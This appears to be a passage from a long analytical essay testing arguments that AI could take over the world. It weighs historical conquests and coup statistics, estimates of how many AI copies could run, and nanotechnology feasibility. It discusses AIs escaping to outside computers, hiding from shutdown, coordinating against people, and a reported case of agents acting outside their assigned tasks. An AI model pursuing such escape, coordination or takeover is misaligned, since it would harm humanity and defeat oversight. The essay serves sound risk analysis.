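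The successful prediction deserves some weight, but the claim about failures is too strong. The critic noted that the Portuguese achieved nothing of note in Japan and even less in China. Pánfilo de Narváez, who led the force that Cortés defeated in 1520, took about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four survived. Pizarro copied Cortés, so the three successes are not independent and should count as perhaps two pieces of evidence. Kokotajlo has admitted to a nagging worry that the conquistadors "really did just all get lucky".

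Japan in the 1850s shows that a large technological lead does not always end in conquest. When American warships arrived in 1853 to demand trade, the technological gap between Japan and the Western powers was arguably no smaller than the one between Spain and the Aztecs. Yet Japan stayed independent and within a few decades had a modern army and economy. Its government fell in 1868, but to Japanese rivals. One explanation, which fits Kokotajlo's account, is that Japanese leaders were not at a disadvantage in diplomacy or experience. They knew, for example, how badly China had fared against Britain in the Opium War. A simpler explanation is that the Western powers wanted treaties and ports and did not seriously try to conquer the country. Japan's case doesn't refute a claim about what is "occasionally" possible, but it is a reason for caution about giving the plan a high probability of success.

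### Hitler and the complexity objection

History can also be used to answer people who think that mathematics rules out a takeover. Their argument draws on computational complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size. For NP-hard problems, nobody knows a method that finds the exact best answer to every large case in a reasonable time, and most experts believe none exists. Planning delivery routes is a standard example. A lorry can make a round trip of 20 towns in about 60 million billion different orders. Since running an economy or a war involves many such problems, a sceptic may conclude that no AI could plan well enough to take over the world.

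Turner (2022) answers this objection in the introduction to his doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*. He argues that humans are physically possible intelligences and have come close to taking over the world, since in 1940 it seemed possible that Adolf Hitler would win. He then imagines someone saying that Hitler could not have conquered the world because supplying an army in North America would have required him to solve NP-hard problems efficiently. Turner thinks the flaw in this argument is easy to see.

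An army needs a supply route that works, not the best possible one. A quartermaster with a map can find a decent route between 20 towns in an afternoon, and the Allies supplied millions of soldiers across the Atlantic. If complexity ruled out a takeover by an AI, it would also rule out much that people have done, so the objection from complexity must be wrong in this form.

But this doesn't show that Hitler could have conquered the world. It "seemed possible" to people in 1940, but he lost. An existence proof requires something that happened, and a near miss is at best evidence that the chance was not negligible. It is doubtful that this was even a near miss. Germany controlled much of continental Europe in 1940, but it had not defeated Britain and was not yet at war with the Soviet Union or the United States. Turner's argument removes one supposed obstacle but not others, such as the size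 of the opposing economies.

Complexity could still limit how far an AI can surpass people. If the best human planners already find nearly optimal solutions to a problem, a superintelligence can't do much better. Like the limits on forecasting that Lawrence described, this would not change the lower bound.

### How often coups succeed

Conquests of whole empires are too rare to estimate a success rate from. Coups are much more common, and they happen in modern states with telephones, police and standing armies, so they are better evidence about the present than the conquest of the Aztec Empire in 1521.

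Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, define a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites within the state to unseat the chief executive. They combined 14 earlier datasets, checked the doubtful cases against news archives, and found 457 attempts in 94 countries, of which 227 (49.7%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 33% in Europe, which had only 12 attempts, to 56% in Asia. Attempts peaked in the mid-1960s and have since become rarer, but 12 of the 18 between 2003 and 2010 succeeded.

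Powell and Thyne still maintain the dataset. They updated it for an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026 and have announced substantial revisions. *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a dissertation that uses their data, counts 245 removals of leaders by coup between 1950 and 2024.

Success in this dataset means holding power for at least seven days, so 50% is a less alarming starting point for a lower bound than it looks. Powell and Thyne chose a week partly to exclude cases like the 1991 Soviet coup, whose leaders deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days. They admit that the threshold is somewhat arbitrary. It is sensible for studying coups, but holding power for a week is much less than a takeover that people can never reverse.

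The plotters are also a highly selected group. Powell and Thyne count only insiders, not rebels, protesters or invading armies. They also exclude plots and rumours, because news reports often miss them and governments sometimes invent them as an excuse for repression. This is reasonable, but it means that a conspiracy the police broke up in time does not count as a failure. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* at the University of Illinois does record conspiracies. It lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies from 1945 to early 2026. The success rate is 54% for attempted coups, and 41% if we count the known conspiracies as failures. Nobody knows how many conspiracies remain undiscovered, or how many officers thought about a coup and decided against it.

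Those officers matter because people mostly attempt coups when they expect to win. *coups and regimes*, a statistical study, treats the expected chance of success as a critical influence on whether anyone tries, and uses a model designed to correct for this kind of selection. Suppose 1,000 officers would like to overthrow their governments. A hundred are well placed and have a 50% chance of success, while the other 900 have a 5% chance. If only the well-placed hundred try, about 50 succeed and the recorded success rate is 50%. If all 1,000 tried, about 95 would succeed and the rate would be 9.5%.

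Whether the higher or the lower rate applies to an AI depends on the AI's position. The officers who succeed 50% of the time have troops under their command and colleagues who owe them favours, so an AI's patience in waiting for a good moment isn't enough to justify using that rate. In the example, an officer who doesn't yet know how well placed he will be, and who resolves to act only if his position turns out to be good, has a 5% chance of ever succeeding, because nine out of ten such officers never act. An AI on a company's servers is more like this officer than like one of the hundred who act.

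### What small groups have needed

Some successful coups have involved very few people. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study of how a small group could use AI to seize a country, says that a few battalions have been enough when they could prevent other forces from intervening. It also gives smaller examples from a book by the political scientist Erica De Bruin. In 1967, 60 soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, and the 1981 coup in Ghana took only ten. In a third, less convincing example, 150 soldiers overthrew Léon M'Ba of Gabon in the 1960s, but French troops restored him within days, so the coup failed by the seven-day rule.

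Ten soldiers cannot defeat an army, so these coups succeeded because the rest of the army stayed out. The reasons Forethought lists for staying out are fear of bloodshed, political pressure, popular support for the plotters, confusion about what is happening, and inertia. Plotters often try to look as though they have already won, since few officers want to die for the losing side. In a sense, then, the reference plan in a coup is to persuade thousands of soldiers not to intervene. Coup attempts are rare in mature democracies because soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

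Holding high office does not guarantee that others will cooperate with a coup. Powell and Thyne recount that Mamadou Dia, the prime minister of Senegal, tried to seize power in 1962 and failed because he could not win support throughout the military. Plotters are still in danger after they take control of the capital. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), an interview on the podcast AXRP, Davidson, who co-wrote the Forethought study, says that other organs of government and important businesses may refuse to go along. He cites a coup in Ghana that met dissatisfaction in many parts of society.

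This dependence on other people has limited every human coup, and Forethought argues that advanced AI could remove it. If a military replaced soldiers with autonomous systems loyal to one person, that person would no longer have to persuade soldiers. If AI could also do the work of civil servants and other workers, strikes and civil disobedience would be much less effective. Forethought focuses mainly on human plotters, but adds that if their AI systems were secretly misaligned, the plotters might hold power only until the AIs took it for themselves.

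An AI that controlled an automated army would have a better chance than any colonel in the dataset, because it could skip the step at which so many colonels failed. But no human coup has worked that way, so the 50% success rate is not evidence about it. The claim that such a coup would work is a forecast that depends on governments automating their armies widely and without adequate safeguards. An AI that had to act before then would still need to get people to cooperate or stand aside, as human plotters do.

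A coup also gives control of only one country, and repeated success would quickly become unlikely. Someone with an independent 50% chance in each country would have about a 0.1% chance of taking ten in a row. Real chances would not be independent, since each success could bring new resources or unite the remaining countries in opposition. Forethought proposes a shortcut. If rapid progress in AI gave one country extreme dominance over all the others, whoever seized that country would effectively control the world. The nearest precedent is the American monopoly on atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949. The United States did not try to conquer the world with it, so nobody knows whether it could have.

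## Basing the bound on many human-level AIs working at once

Cortés and the colonels depended on people who could have refused to help them. A party that could produce its own followers would need fewer such people. Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, argues that AIs could defeat humanity this way, meaning they could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, even if none of them were cleverer than a capable person. He assumes for the sake of argument that people keep building AIs that coordinate to overthrow humanity, and leaves aside why the AIs would want to.

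Whoever built the first human-level AI could soon run hundreds of millions of copies of it. The copies could earn money, rent more computers and run more copies, until they rivalled humanity in numbers and resources. Karnofsky compares them to a huge and growing population of highly skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He thinks we should worry about such people, and therefore about AIs without bodies.

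This form of the lower bound assumes the least about an AI's ability. Yudkowsky's version needs a system far more capable than people, and MIRI's needs its nation of sped-up scientists. Karnofsky's needs only an AI that can do whatever a person working remotely can do, so the matching premise holds almost automatically for any plan made up of remote work. But his version makes it harder to find a reference plan. No group of several hundred million people has ever pursued one secret aim through computers alone, so its chance of success is a guess. The argument also simply assumes that the AIs would cooperate.

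### Counting the copies

Karnofsky's estimate depends on the fact that training an AI takes far more computation than running it. Let *C* be the number of arithmetic operations used in training, *c* the number per second that one copy needs to run, and *T* the number of seconds in a year. The computation that trained the AI could then run *N* copies for a year:

*N* = *C* / (*c* × *T*)

Karnofsky takes *C* as 10^30 and *c* as 10^14. With *T* at 3.15 × 10^7, this gives about 320 million copies, which he rounds to 300 million. If the training took three months instead of a year, the computers used for it would have to be four times as powerful, so they could run about 1.3 billion copies at once.

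Both inputs come from a report on "biological anchors" by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who based her estimate of the computation that human-level AI would need partly on the human brain. Karnofsky's figure for the computation needed to run one such AI is a tenth of her central estimate, and his figure for training computation is ten times her central estimate of what would be available in 2036. With her central figures for both, the count falls to 3.2 million. Karnofsky says that her central estimates would strengthen his point, because they imply that human-level AI arrives later and takes much more computation to train. He is right, but the same reasoning implies that the count shrinks if human-level AI arrives early.

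Training runs are still far smaller than 10^30 operations. The institute Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26, as the largest known, and says that training computation for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year. Nesov (2026), in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, estimates 1.3 × 10^27 for the largest models of 2026. He also estimates that such a model uses about 1.3 trillion parameters, its adjustable numbers, to produce each token, which is a word or part of a word. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, so one copy producing 60 to 80 tokens a second needs about 1.8 × 10^14 operations per second, close to Karnofsky's figure. The formula then gives about 230,000 copies running for a year, roughly the number of people one large company employs.

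Other estimates start from the computers that developers use to serve customers. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, from October 2025, divides the tokens OpenAI could generate in a day by the tokens that equal a person's working day, and gets about 7 million workers, with a range of 400,000 to 300 million. This figure covers only the tasks that AI can already do, so it does not mean that OpenAI could replace 7 million employees. Dividing OpenAI's computing power by that of a human brain gives only about 100,000 workers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar token method and gets between 2 million and 200 million researchers for one developer. It assumes that an expert-level AI would cost no more to run than current systems.

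Most of the uncertainty comes from how many tokens equal a day of human work. Epoch AI estimates 240,000 based on how fast people think, but 800,000 to 8 million based on how many GPT-5 used on software tasks. The higher figures seem more relevant because a plan requires completed work, not just thought.

Better software can leave the initial number of copies unchanged. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that the computation needed to train a language model to a fixed standard halved every 8.4 months from 2012 to 2023. Running costs, after allowing for cheaper hardware, have fallen at a similar rate. If *C* and *c* fall together, *N* stays the same, so software progress before the first human-level AI brings its arrival forward without increasing the initial number of copies. Later progress does increase the number, because the developer still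 has the computers and each copy needs less computation.

This later growth could be fast. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* combines a tenfold yearly gain in running efficiency with a 2.5-fold yearly increase in computing power, which would allow 25 times as many copies each year. If running costs instead halved every 8.4 months, efficiency would grow about 2.7-fold a year and the number of copies about 6.7-fold. Starting from 230,000 copies, reaching 320 million would take a little over two years at the faster rate and nearly four at the slower one.

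Copies of an AI could also run on computers outside the company that developed it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. A commenter on *Counting AGIs*, a forum post with similar calculations, points out that an AI that escaped human control might try to run copies on most of the world's computers. That could mean seven to ten times as many copies as OpenAI's computers could run, but the AI would also have to get access to computers other people own, and that step could fail.

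Even 320 million copies is slightly less than the population of the United States, and only about 6% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky's claim that AIs could outnumber humanity therefore depends on later growth as well as the initial number of copies.

### What copying adds and what speed adds

People take about twenty years to grow up and learn a profession, but a copy of a trained AI can start work at once with everything the original knows. Trammell (2026) adds, in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, that copies can share code and records of experiments without onboarding, and would presumably not leave to start a rival firm. If they can also learn on the job, one copy's experience could be shared with all the others.

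Copying helps most when workers can do different parts of a job at the same time. A hundred workers can read a hundred reports in a day. But if each step of a hundred-day calculation needs the result of the previous step, finishing it in a day requires a worker who is a hundred times faster. Speed also gives more time to think about each reply in a conflict, so an AI that thinks ten times faster than its opponents gets ten days of thought in a one-day crisis.

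An AI can produce words faster than a person without finishing work faster. Epoch AI's figure for human thought comes to about eight tokens a second, so a model that produces 70 generates tokens nearly nine times as fast. But GPT-5 typically needed between 100,000 and a million tokens for a software task that takes a person an hour. At 70 tokens a second, the model would take between 24 minutes and four hours, depending on the task.

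There is also a trade-off between the number of copies and their speed, because both depend on the same computing power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that a developer can use extra computing power to run more copies, to give each one more time to reason, or to run fewer but smarter models. Computing power that can run 320 million copies at human speed might instead run 3.2 million at a hundred times that speed, with the same total amount of thinking. Anyone who multiplies the full number of copies by a large gain in speed needs to show that the estimate of their number did not already include that gain.

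### Why more thinking is not physical power

Suppose a plan would take people ten years, with eight spent thinking and two spent on construction and experiments. Thinking a hundred times faster would reduce the eight years to about a month, so the plan would take just over two years. Even faster thinking could not bring it below two years unless the AI also found a way to build or experiment faster. Similarly, Trammell observes that no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test each improvement. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, by Benjamin Jones, presents a model of research in which such bottlenecks help determine how much AI can speed up a field.

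Karnofsky answers that the copies could use money, human allies and remotely operated machines. He expects people to provide much of this, because companies will profit from running huge numbers of AIs and may give them control of robots and weapons. The argument is strongest if that happens, but then much of the AIs' power comes from the positions people have given them. Without such positions, a hundred million remote workers could sell a great deal of labour but would have no direct way to force anyone to obey.

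The copies also need electricity. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI's computers had a capacity of about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the hardware they use. A copy stops as soon as someone cuts the power to its computer, whereas an army can keep fighting for a while after losing its supplies.

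Karnofsky accepts that this would make a takeover harder. He thinks a large population of AIs would probably still find some way to protect itself, for example by getting human allies to provide computers that the authorities did not know were a threat. He offers such examples as speculation, so they do not show that the plan would work. He also grants that if people realised the danger early enough, they could greatly reduce the AIs' numbers by attacking the few places where most of the computers are. The AIs would therefore have to become secure before they could rely on their numbers for protection.

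Karnofsky also considers a more careful world in which people run only a few human-level AIs. He quotes Carl Shulman's description of it as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks", since any AI that got hold of the unused computing power could multiply quickly. This is a good reason not to treat a small initial population as safe. The first escape would also matter much more in this world, because a few copies would have to manage it without the help of many others.

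Even if the AIs were secure from shutdown, they would still depend on the people who run power grids and chip factories, as AI Impacts pointed out. A defender of the argument can reply that the AIs need not replace those people immediately. The Spaniards made Peru's conquered population mine silver for them. But workers who run power stations can also sabotage them. Until machines could do this work, humans might still be able to reverse the takeover.

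### Whether the copies would make a good workforce

Identical workers make the same mistakes. If each person has a 90% chance of noticing a flaw in a plan, at least one of ten people judging independently will almost certainly notice it, but ten identical copies given the same information may all miss it. Trammell writes that even if every copy of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 were as clever as Einstein, a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He calls this a severe limitation of current systems, but expects that developers could eventually make teams of AIs more varied than human teams, because neural networks are easier to alter than brains. Until then, a large group of copies protects against a bad plan much less than the same number of independent workers would.

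Adding workers also brings diminishing returns. Epoch AI puts the combined staff of the leading AI developers at around 10,000, so 320 million copies would be 32,000 times as many. If research output grew only with the square root of the number of researchers, the copies would produce about 180 times as much. Trammell argues that there may also be a ceiling, because only so many researchers can do useful work at any given time, and raising that number is itself a research problem. He expects copies to be easier to coordinate than people, which might raise the ceiling sharply once without removing it.

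The copies could try to overcome diminishing returns by improving themselves. Chan and colleagues use a ratio, *r*, to compare how strongly progress responds to more research labour with how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Once AI does all the research, progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below. They cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research, but the 90% range extends below 1 in two of them. They also warn that shortages of computing power for experiments could slow progress, so the estimates do not settle whether the number of copies would grow explosively.

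Diminishing returns matter less for the lower bound than for the most an AI population could achieve. If a reference plan needs 10,000 skilled remote workers, it doesn't matter that the next million would add little. Diminishing returns are a much more serious problem for a plan that requires the AI copies to invent something decades ahead of everyone else.

The copies might also refuse to cooperate, since having the same training does not guarantee that their goals are compatible. Two copies that want the world to be a certain way share an aim, but if each wants to stay running, they may compete for the same computer. Karnofsky assumes cooperation and says little about it beyond noting that AIs could easily communicate, for example by email. He argues that if the AIs did cooperate, it would not help for many companies and governments to have their own, because the AIs meant to defend people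 would side against them.

Some evidence suggests that AIs can coordinate without being told to. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately coordinated and acted outside their assigned tasks. But these agents were working on similar short tasks, so they had an obvious reason to help each other. We cannot tell from this incident whether copies of an AI would stay loyal to a long and risky plan against people.

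A plan shared by 320 million copies would be hard to keep secret. If one copy in a million reported it, there would be about 320 informants. Not knowing who else will join stops officers from joining a coup. Copies may be unusually good at predicting one another, which would spare them this uncertainty. But because the copies are so similar, an argument or a change in training that turned one against the plan could turn many others against it too.

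### Amodei's country of geniuses

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei (2026) uses the idea of a large AI population to assess the risks of the technology his company, Anthropic, is developing. He describes "powerful AI" as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to work on its own for weeks. A developer could run millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, though the physical world might slow them down. He calls these copies a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

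Amodei then asks the reader to imagine that a country of 50 million such geniuses appears around 2027, and that a national security adviser has to assess the danger. The adviser would ask whether the country was hostile and could dominate the world militarily, whether terrorists could use its people to cause destruction, and whether a dictator or company could use it to seize power. Even a peaceful country might cause mass unemployment or concentrate wealth, and the rapid changes it set off could be destabilising in other ways. Amodei thinks a competent adviser might call it the most serious threat to national security in a century.

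He writes that the country would have "a fairly good shot" at takeover if it chose to try. He answers the objection that the AIs would lack bodies by saying that they could control existing robots and speed up the design of new ones, and that people already do a great deal for others they have never met. He thinks the main uncertainty is whether the country would choose to try, and he rejects the view that powerful AI will inevitably seek control. He still considers the risk real, because training can produce strange and destructive behaviour that developers do not foresee.

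Amodei's bound assumes more than Karnofsky's because his workers are more capable than the best people, as well as numerous. Comparing them to a country also implies advantages that the AIs may not have. A real country has territory, power stations and usually an army, while a data centre stands on land that another government controls. Karnofsky's people on another planet resemble the AIs more closely because they have no physical presence on Earth, but nobody here could switch them off.

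## Basing the bound on technology that physics allows

The geniuses in Amodei's data centre would depend much less on other people's power stations if they could invent machines that ran on sunlight and built copies of themselves. Engineers can't yet build such machines, so a lower bound based on them has to come from calculations about what the machines could do rather than from records of past conflicts.

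The American engineer Eric Drexler calls this kind of calculation exploratory engineering, which he describes as exploring "the timeless implications of known physical law" (quoted in the economist Robin Hanson's *My Critique Of Drexler*, 2013). An engineer picks a design, usually a crude one because it is easier to analyse, and calculates its performance from established physics. Where a number is uncertain, the engineer assumes an unfavourable value. If the calculation shows that the design still works, future technology should be able to do at least that much.

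### From rockets to *Nanosystems*

Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, used the method before it had a name. As Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) recounts, he argued in 1903 that rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before one reached space. His equation gives the speed a rocket gains, *v*, from the speed of its exhaust, *u*, and the ratio of its mass with full tanks to its mass with empty ones:

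*v* = *u* × ln(full mass / empty mass)

Escaping Earth's gravity takes a speed of about 11.2 kilometres per second. Burning liquid hydrogen in liquid oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres per second, so a rocket using them has to weigh about 13 times as much full as empty, before allowing for air resistance and other losses. Such a rocket is difficult but imaginable. Gunpowder gives an exhaust speed of roughly 1 kilometre per second, so a gunpowder rocket would have to weigh about 73,000 times as much full as empty.

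The calculation ruled out gunpowder, but not solid fuels in general. Chemists later made solid fuels with a much faster exhaust, and rockets that burn only solid fuel have put satellites into orbit. The method is better at setting lower bounds than upper ones, because one working design is enough to show that a feat is possible, but one failed design shows little about the others.

Epoch AI also credits the writer Arthur C. Clarke with describing communications satellites about 19 years early. *Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence*, an opinion article in a computing magazine, adds the example of Alan Turing, who worked out in the 1930s what computers could and could not do, several years before anyone knew how to build one. Epoch AI admits that it chose examples to suit its point, and that the record might look far worse if we could see all the failures.

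Drexler's book *Nanosystems* (1992) applies the method to machines with parts only thousands of atoms in size. These machines would build things by guiding reactive molecules into place, a process called mechanosynthesis. Rintamaki (2024), in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, quotes the book's list of what appears achievable, which includes assembling a kilogram of objects in under three hours and factories that could double their own capital stock in the same time.

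Drexler's assumptions were deliberately cautious. For example, he analysed computers made of sliding diamond rods because in 1992 their behaviour was easier to calculate than that of electronic ones. According to *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online resource for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, a later and less cautious analysis by Drexler and Ralph Merkle found that a computer could give off 10,000 times less heat per operation. Robert Freitas was also cautious when he designed an artificial red blood cell on paper in 1998. He calculated that its shell would withstand 100,000 atmospheres, but assumed a pressure of only 1,000 and still found that it would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as natural cells of the same volume.

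Such margins protect a design against somewhat inaccurate numbers, but not against a problem the designer overlooked. The Nobel-winning chemist Richard Smalley thought Drexler had overlooked two. Starting in 2001, he argued that the manipulating tools would be too fat to fit around a reaction and too sticky to let go of an atom. Drexler replied that a tool needs only a few atoms at the reaction site and that experimenters had already placed single atoms. Rintamaki thinks Drexler won the debate. Even Philip Moriarty, a Nottingham physicist who is sceptical of Drexler's programme, says in IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly* that Smalley "misunderstood key aspects of mechanosynthesis".

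The physicist Richard Jones raised doubts that are harder to dismiss. In *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, he argues that the field's supporters seriously underestimate surface forces, which are very strong at the nanoscale, and Brownian motion, the constant jostling of small objects by surrounding molecules. He expects the worst problems in machines that work in ordinary surroundings rather than in a very cold vacuum, and the machines in Yudkowsky's scenario would have to work outdoors. In *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology*, Freitas and Merkle (2008) answered a related article by Jones and called several of the problems he listed "research challenges, not showstoppers".

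The grant-maker Open Philanthropy looked into the technology and found little consensus on whether it is feasible, how to develop it, or when anyone might. So even the claim that physics allows these machines is disputed. Hanson, however, thinks little in *Nanosystems* is likely to be very wrong, though he criticises Drexler on other grounds.

### From possible to buildable

Yudkowsky's 2022 scenario relies on this literature. He writes in *AGI Ruin* that its lower bounds "are sufficient to carry the point". But his scenario could work only if the machines are possible, a superintelligence could design them, and it could get them built quickly, with few experiments. Exploratory engineering supports only the first of these conditions.

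Suppose someone thinks there is a 0.9 chance that the machines are possible, a 0.8 chance that a superintelligence could then design them, and a 0.1 chance that it could then get them built quickly. The chance of all three is 0.072. Proof that physics allows the machines would raise that only to 0.08, while evidence that increased the chance of quick construction to 0.5 would raise it to 0.36.

A working device can come long after a correct calculation. In 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman calculated that all the world's books would fit in a speck of material one two-hundredth of an inch wide, if each bit of information took up 100 atoms. He knew this estimate was safe because DNA stores a bit in about 50 atoms. More than sixty years later, according to *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, a tiny memory card holds about one fifty-seventh as much in a larger space. Yudkowsky and Soares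 rightly present this as a success for Feynman's way of reasoning, but a huge industry has spent those decades making memory smaller and still hasn't reached his figure.

Hanson makes the same criticism of Drexler, whom he calls one of his heroes. He accepts that physics allows manufacturing far better than today's, but cites the saying that "one shouldn't confuse a clear vision with a short distance". He finds no argument in Drexler's work for expecting it to arrive suddenly, only the point that someone who already had it could do many things fast. He points out that jets can circle the world quickly, but that hardly meant the first industrial nation could take over the world.

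Hanson guessed in 2013 that the field had come 10% to 30% of the way in 27 years and had one to three centuries left, though a steady pace would give about 60 to 240 years. A reader replied that this might be right for human researchers but not if machine intelligence did much of the work. Hanson's figure is therefore more useful as a rough measure of how much work is left than as a forecast of how long an AI would need to do it.

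### What happened in the laboratory

In *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023), a computational physicist who writes as titotal investigated how far the research had got. The title comes from Yudkowsky's name for the machines in his scenario, a phrase titotal could not find in any scientific paper. The closest research was on building with diamond a few atoms at a time. Freitas and Merkle led a collaboration on this from the early 2000s and hoped to have commercial nanofactories by 2030.

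Almost all of their work was theoretical. One paper simulated a tool meant to place a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. A tool can't grip atoms, so it has to bond to them and then break the bond. titotal compares this to laying bricks by gluing your hand to each brick and ripping it away. In the simulations, the better of two tools failed to leave the carbon behind four times out of five. A later paper reported that the same tool succeeded every time in a more advanced simulation, which titotal finds hard to believe.

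An experiment could have answered the question, but the collaboration had only one experimental team, led by Moriarty. After ten months of work on diamond, the team had a few poorly resolved images of its surface. Whenever the tip of their microscope lost its shape, they had to move it to a metal sample, repair it and move it back. Without a clear image, they could not have told whether an atom had landed in the right place. They moved on to silicon and managed to operate a tiny mechanical switch. titotal found barely any mention of the diamond approach after 2013.

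Moriarty told titotal that nobody had yet assembled even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure with this kind of microscope, 33 years after IBM researchers spelled out the company's name in xenon atoms. Rintamaki, writing a year later, gave most weight to a 2003 experiment in which a Japanese group picked up single silicon atoms and put them down again. He described the years that followed as a bit of an "experimental dark age" and hoped to repeat the experiment himself.

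titotal doubts that an AI could replace experiments with calculation. The equations of quantum mechanics describe molecules very well, but exact solutions become impossibly large. Suppose a computer allows ten positions for an electron along each of three dimensions, or 1,000 altogether. To describe the 28 electrons in one sodium atom and one chlorine atom, it would have to store 1,000^28, or 10^84, numbers, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Chemists use approximations instead, and a good one can still take days or weeks on a supercomputer.

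The AI may need only an approximation, just as an army doesn't need the shortest possible supply route. But the approximation has to be accurate enough to tell a tool that works from one that doesn't, and the two simulations of the carbon tool gave opposite results.

titotal guessed that nanofactories were at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they ever came, and that diamond was probably the wrong material. AI would speed up calculations and some laboratory work, but people would still have to order parts, prepare samples and find out why the last experiment had failed. titotal therefore thought that nanomachines would be a poor plan for an enemy of humanity, at least as things stood, and that people would have a very good chance of detecting and stopping it. The analysis covered only the next decade or so and assumed no explosion in AI ability.

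Some readers of titotal's essay objected that we can learn little from it about a superintelligence. One wrote that a convincing objection would have to come from physics, such as a proof that the necessary chemical bonds take more energy than the machine could store. Such a limit would apply to any designer, whereas a superintelligence might overcome the difficulties of one underfunded human project. This is a good reason not to use the 60-year guess as a forecast for superintelligence. But anyone who wants to base a lower bound on nanotechnology has to give a positive reason to expect quick construction, and there isn't one in the laboratory record.

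### Why a first attempt would probably fail

Engineers sometimes build a complicated machine that works the first time. An experienced engineer can design a new circuit board, order the parts and have a good chance of it working when switched on, because other people have spent years testing each component. The components of a nanofactory don't exist, so nobody has tested them. An AI would have to get them made, measure how they behave and redesign the ones that fail, and it would learn little about them from unrelated experiments. It would need a good laboratory, with people working in it until robots can run one.

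Progress might be much faster once the basic parts were reliable. Chip designers simulate a transistor in detail, but can then treat it as a simple component and combine billions of them. Similarly, an AI might need many experiments to get its first few parts working, but far fewer to combine them.

Yudkowsky makes a related argument about people in *AGI Ruin*. He expects humans to fail at making a superintelligence safe because they must get it right on the first critical try, whereas science normally allows unlimited retries. He also grants that an AI doing a huge task in the world would not get 1,000 failed attempts, because people would notice. He can consistently expect an AI to succeed where humans fail because he thinks minds much smarter than ours would learn from less evidence. Calculations about the finished machine can't settle whether he is right about that.

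### The case for quick construction

Living cells show that tiny self-copying machines are possible. Algae run on sunlight and can double their numbers in less than a day. Their ribosomes work like small programmable factories, assembling proteins from genetic instructions. In animals and plants, proteins made the same way help to make other materials, including bone and wood.

Yudkowsky and Soares treat biology as a conservative bound because evolution is limited in what it can produce. It can reach a new design only through small changes that are each useful. For example, a nerve in the giraffe runs about fifteen feet, from the brain down to the heart and back up to the throat, because rerouting it would take several changes at once. Evolution also builds mostly with proteins, which are held in their folded shapes by weak forces, while an engineer could choose stronger materials.

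The existence of cells does not prove that much stronger machines can copy themselves. Strength has a drawback in this kind of work because a tool that bonds tightly to its load, as the carbon tool did, has trouble letting go. Cells are also weak evidence of how quickly such machines could be developed, since evolution took billions of years to produce cells. An AI could save a great deal of time by starting from existing cells, but it would still have to make them do something no cell has ever done.

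To argue that a superintelligence could design the machines, Yudkowsky points to progress on proteins. Critics used to ask him how even a superintelligence could predict how a protein folds without planet-sized computers. Then Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which was nowhere near superintelligent, learned to predict the structures of most proteins. Its success is a good reason not to call a design problem hopeless just because the exact calculation is infeasible. However, AlphaFold 2 learned from about 170,000 protein structures that experimenters had worked out over several decades. Nobody has a comparable collection for nanomachines made of hard materials, so an AI might need to make many measurements to repeat that success.

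In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, Yudkowsky and Soares concede that even a civilisation of extremely intelligent reasoners must sometimes wait for experimental results, but they argue that thinking can replace much of the testing. A clever reasoner may realise that old data already contain the answer, find a faster test, or run many rough tests in parallel. It could also build a device that works whichever of its ten best guesses is right.

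One of their examples is Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity. Astronomers tested it on new data during the solar eclipse of 1919, but careful thinkers already had good reason to believe it because it explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had measured long before. It is hard to see which old measurements Moriarty's team could have used to work out how to get a clear image of diamond.

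The Human Genome Project is a closer comparison. It finished two years ahead of schedule, and researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years, using better methods and equipment. People can evidently remove a bottleneck by working on it, and an AI might do this faster, but even with these improvements the project took thirteen years.

In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that the physical possibility of these machines doesn't mean that early smarter-than-human AIs could build them. Their "best guess" is that a superintelligence could, because they think the problem mostly requires thought and don't expect testing to take very long. They add that their book doesn't depend on this guess and that they deliberately avoided relying on it in the book's takeover story. One of titotal's readers replied that easy nanotechnology is central to one version of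 the danger, in which everyone dies without warning and the AI no longer needs human supply chains. An AI without such technology might still take over, but it would depend on people for longer.

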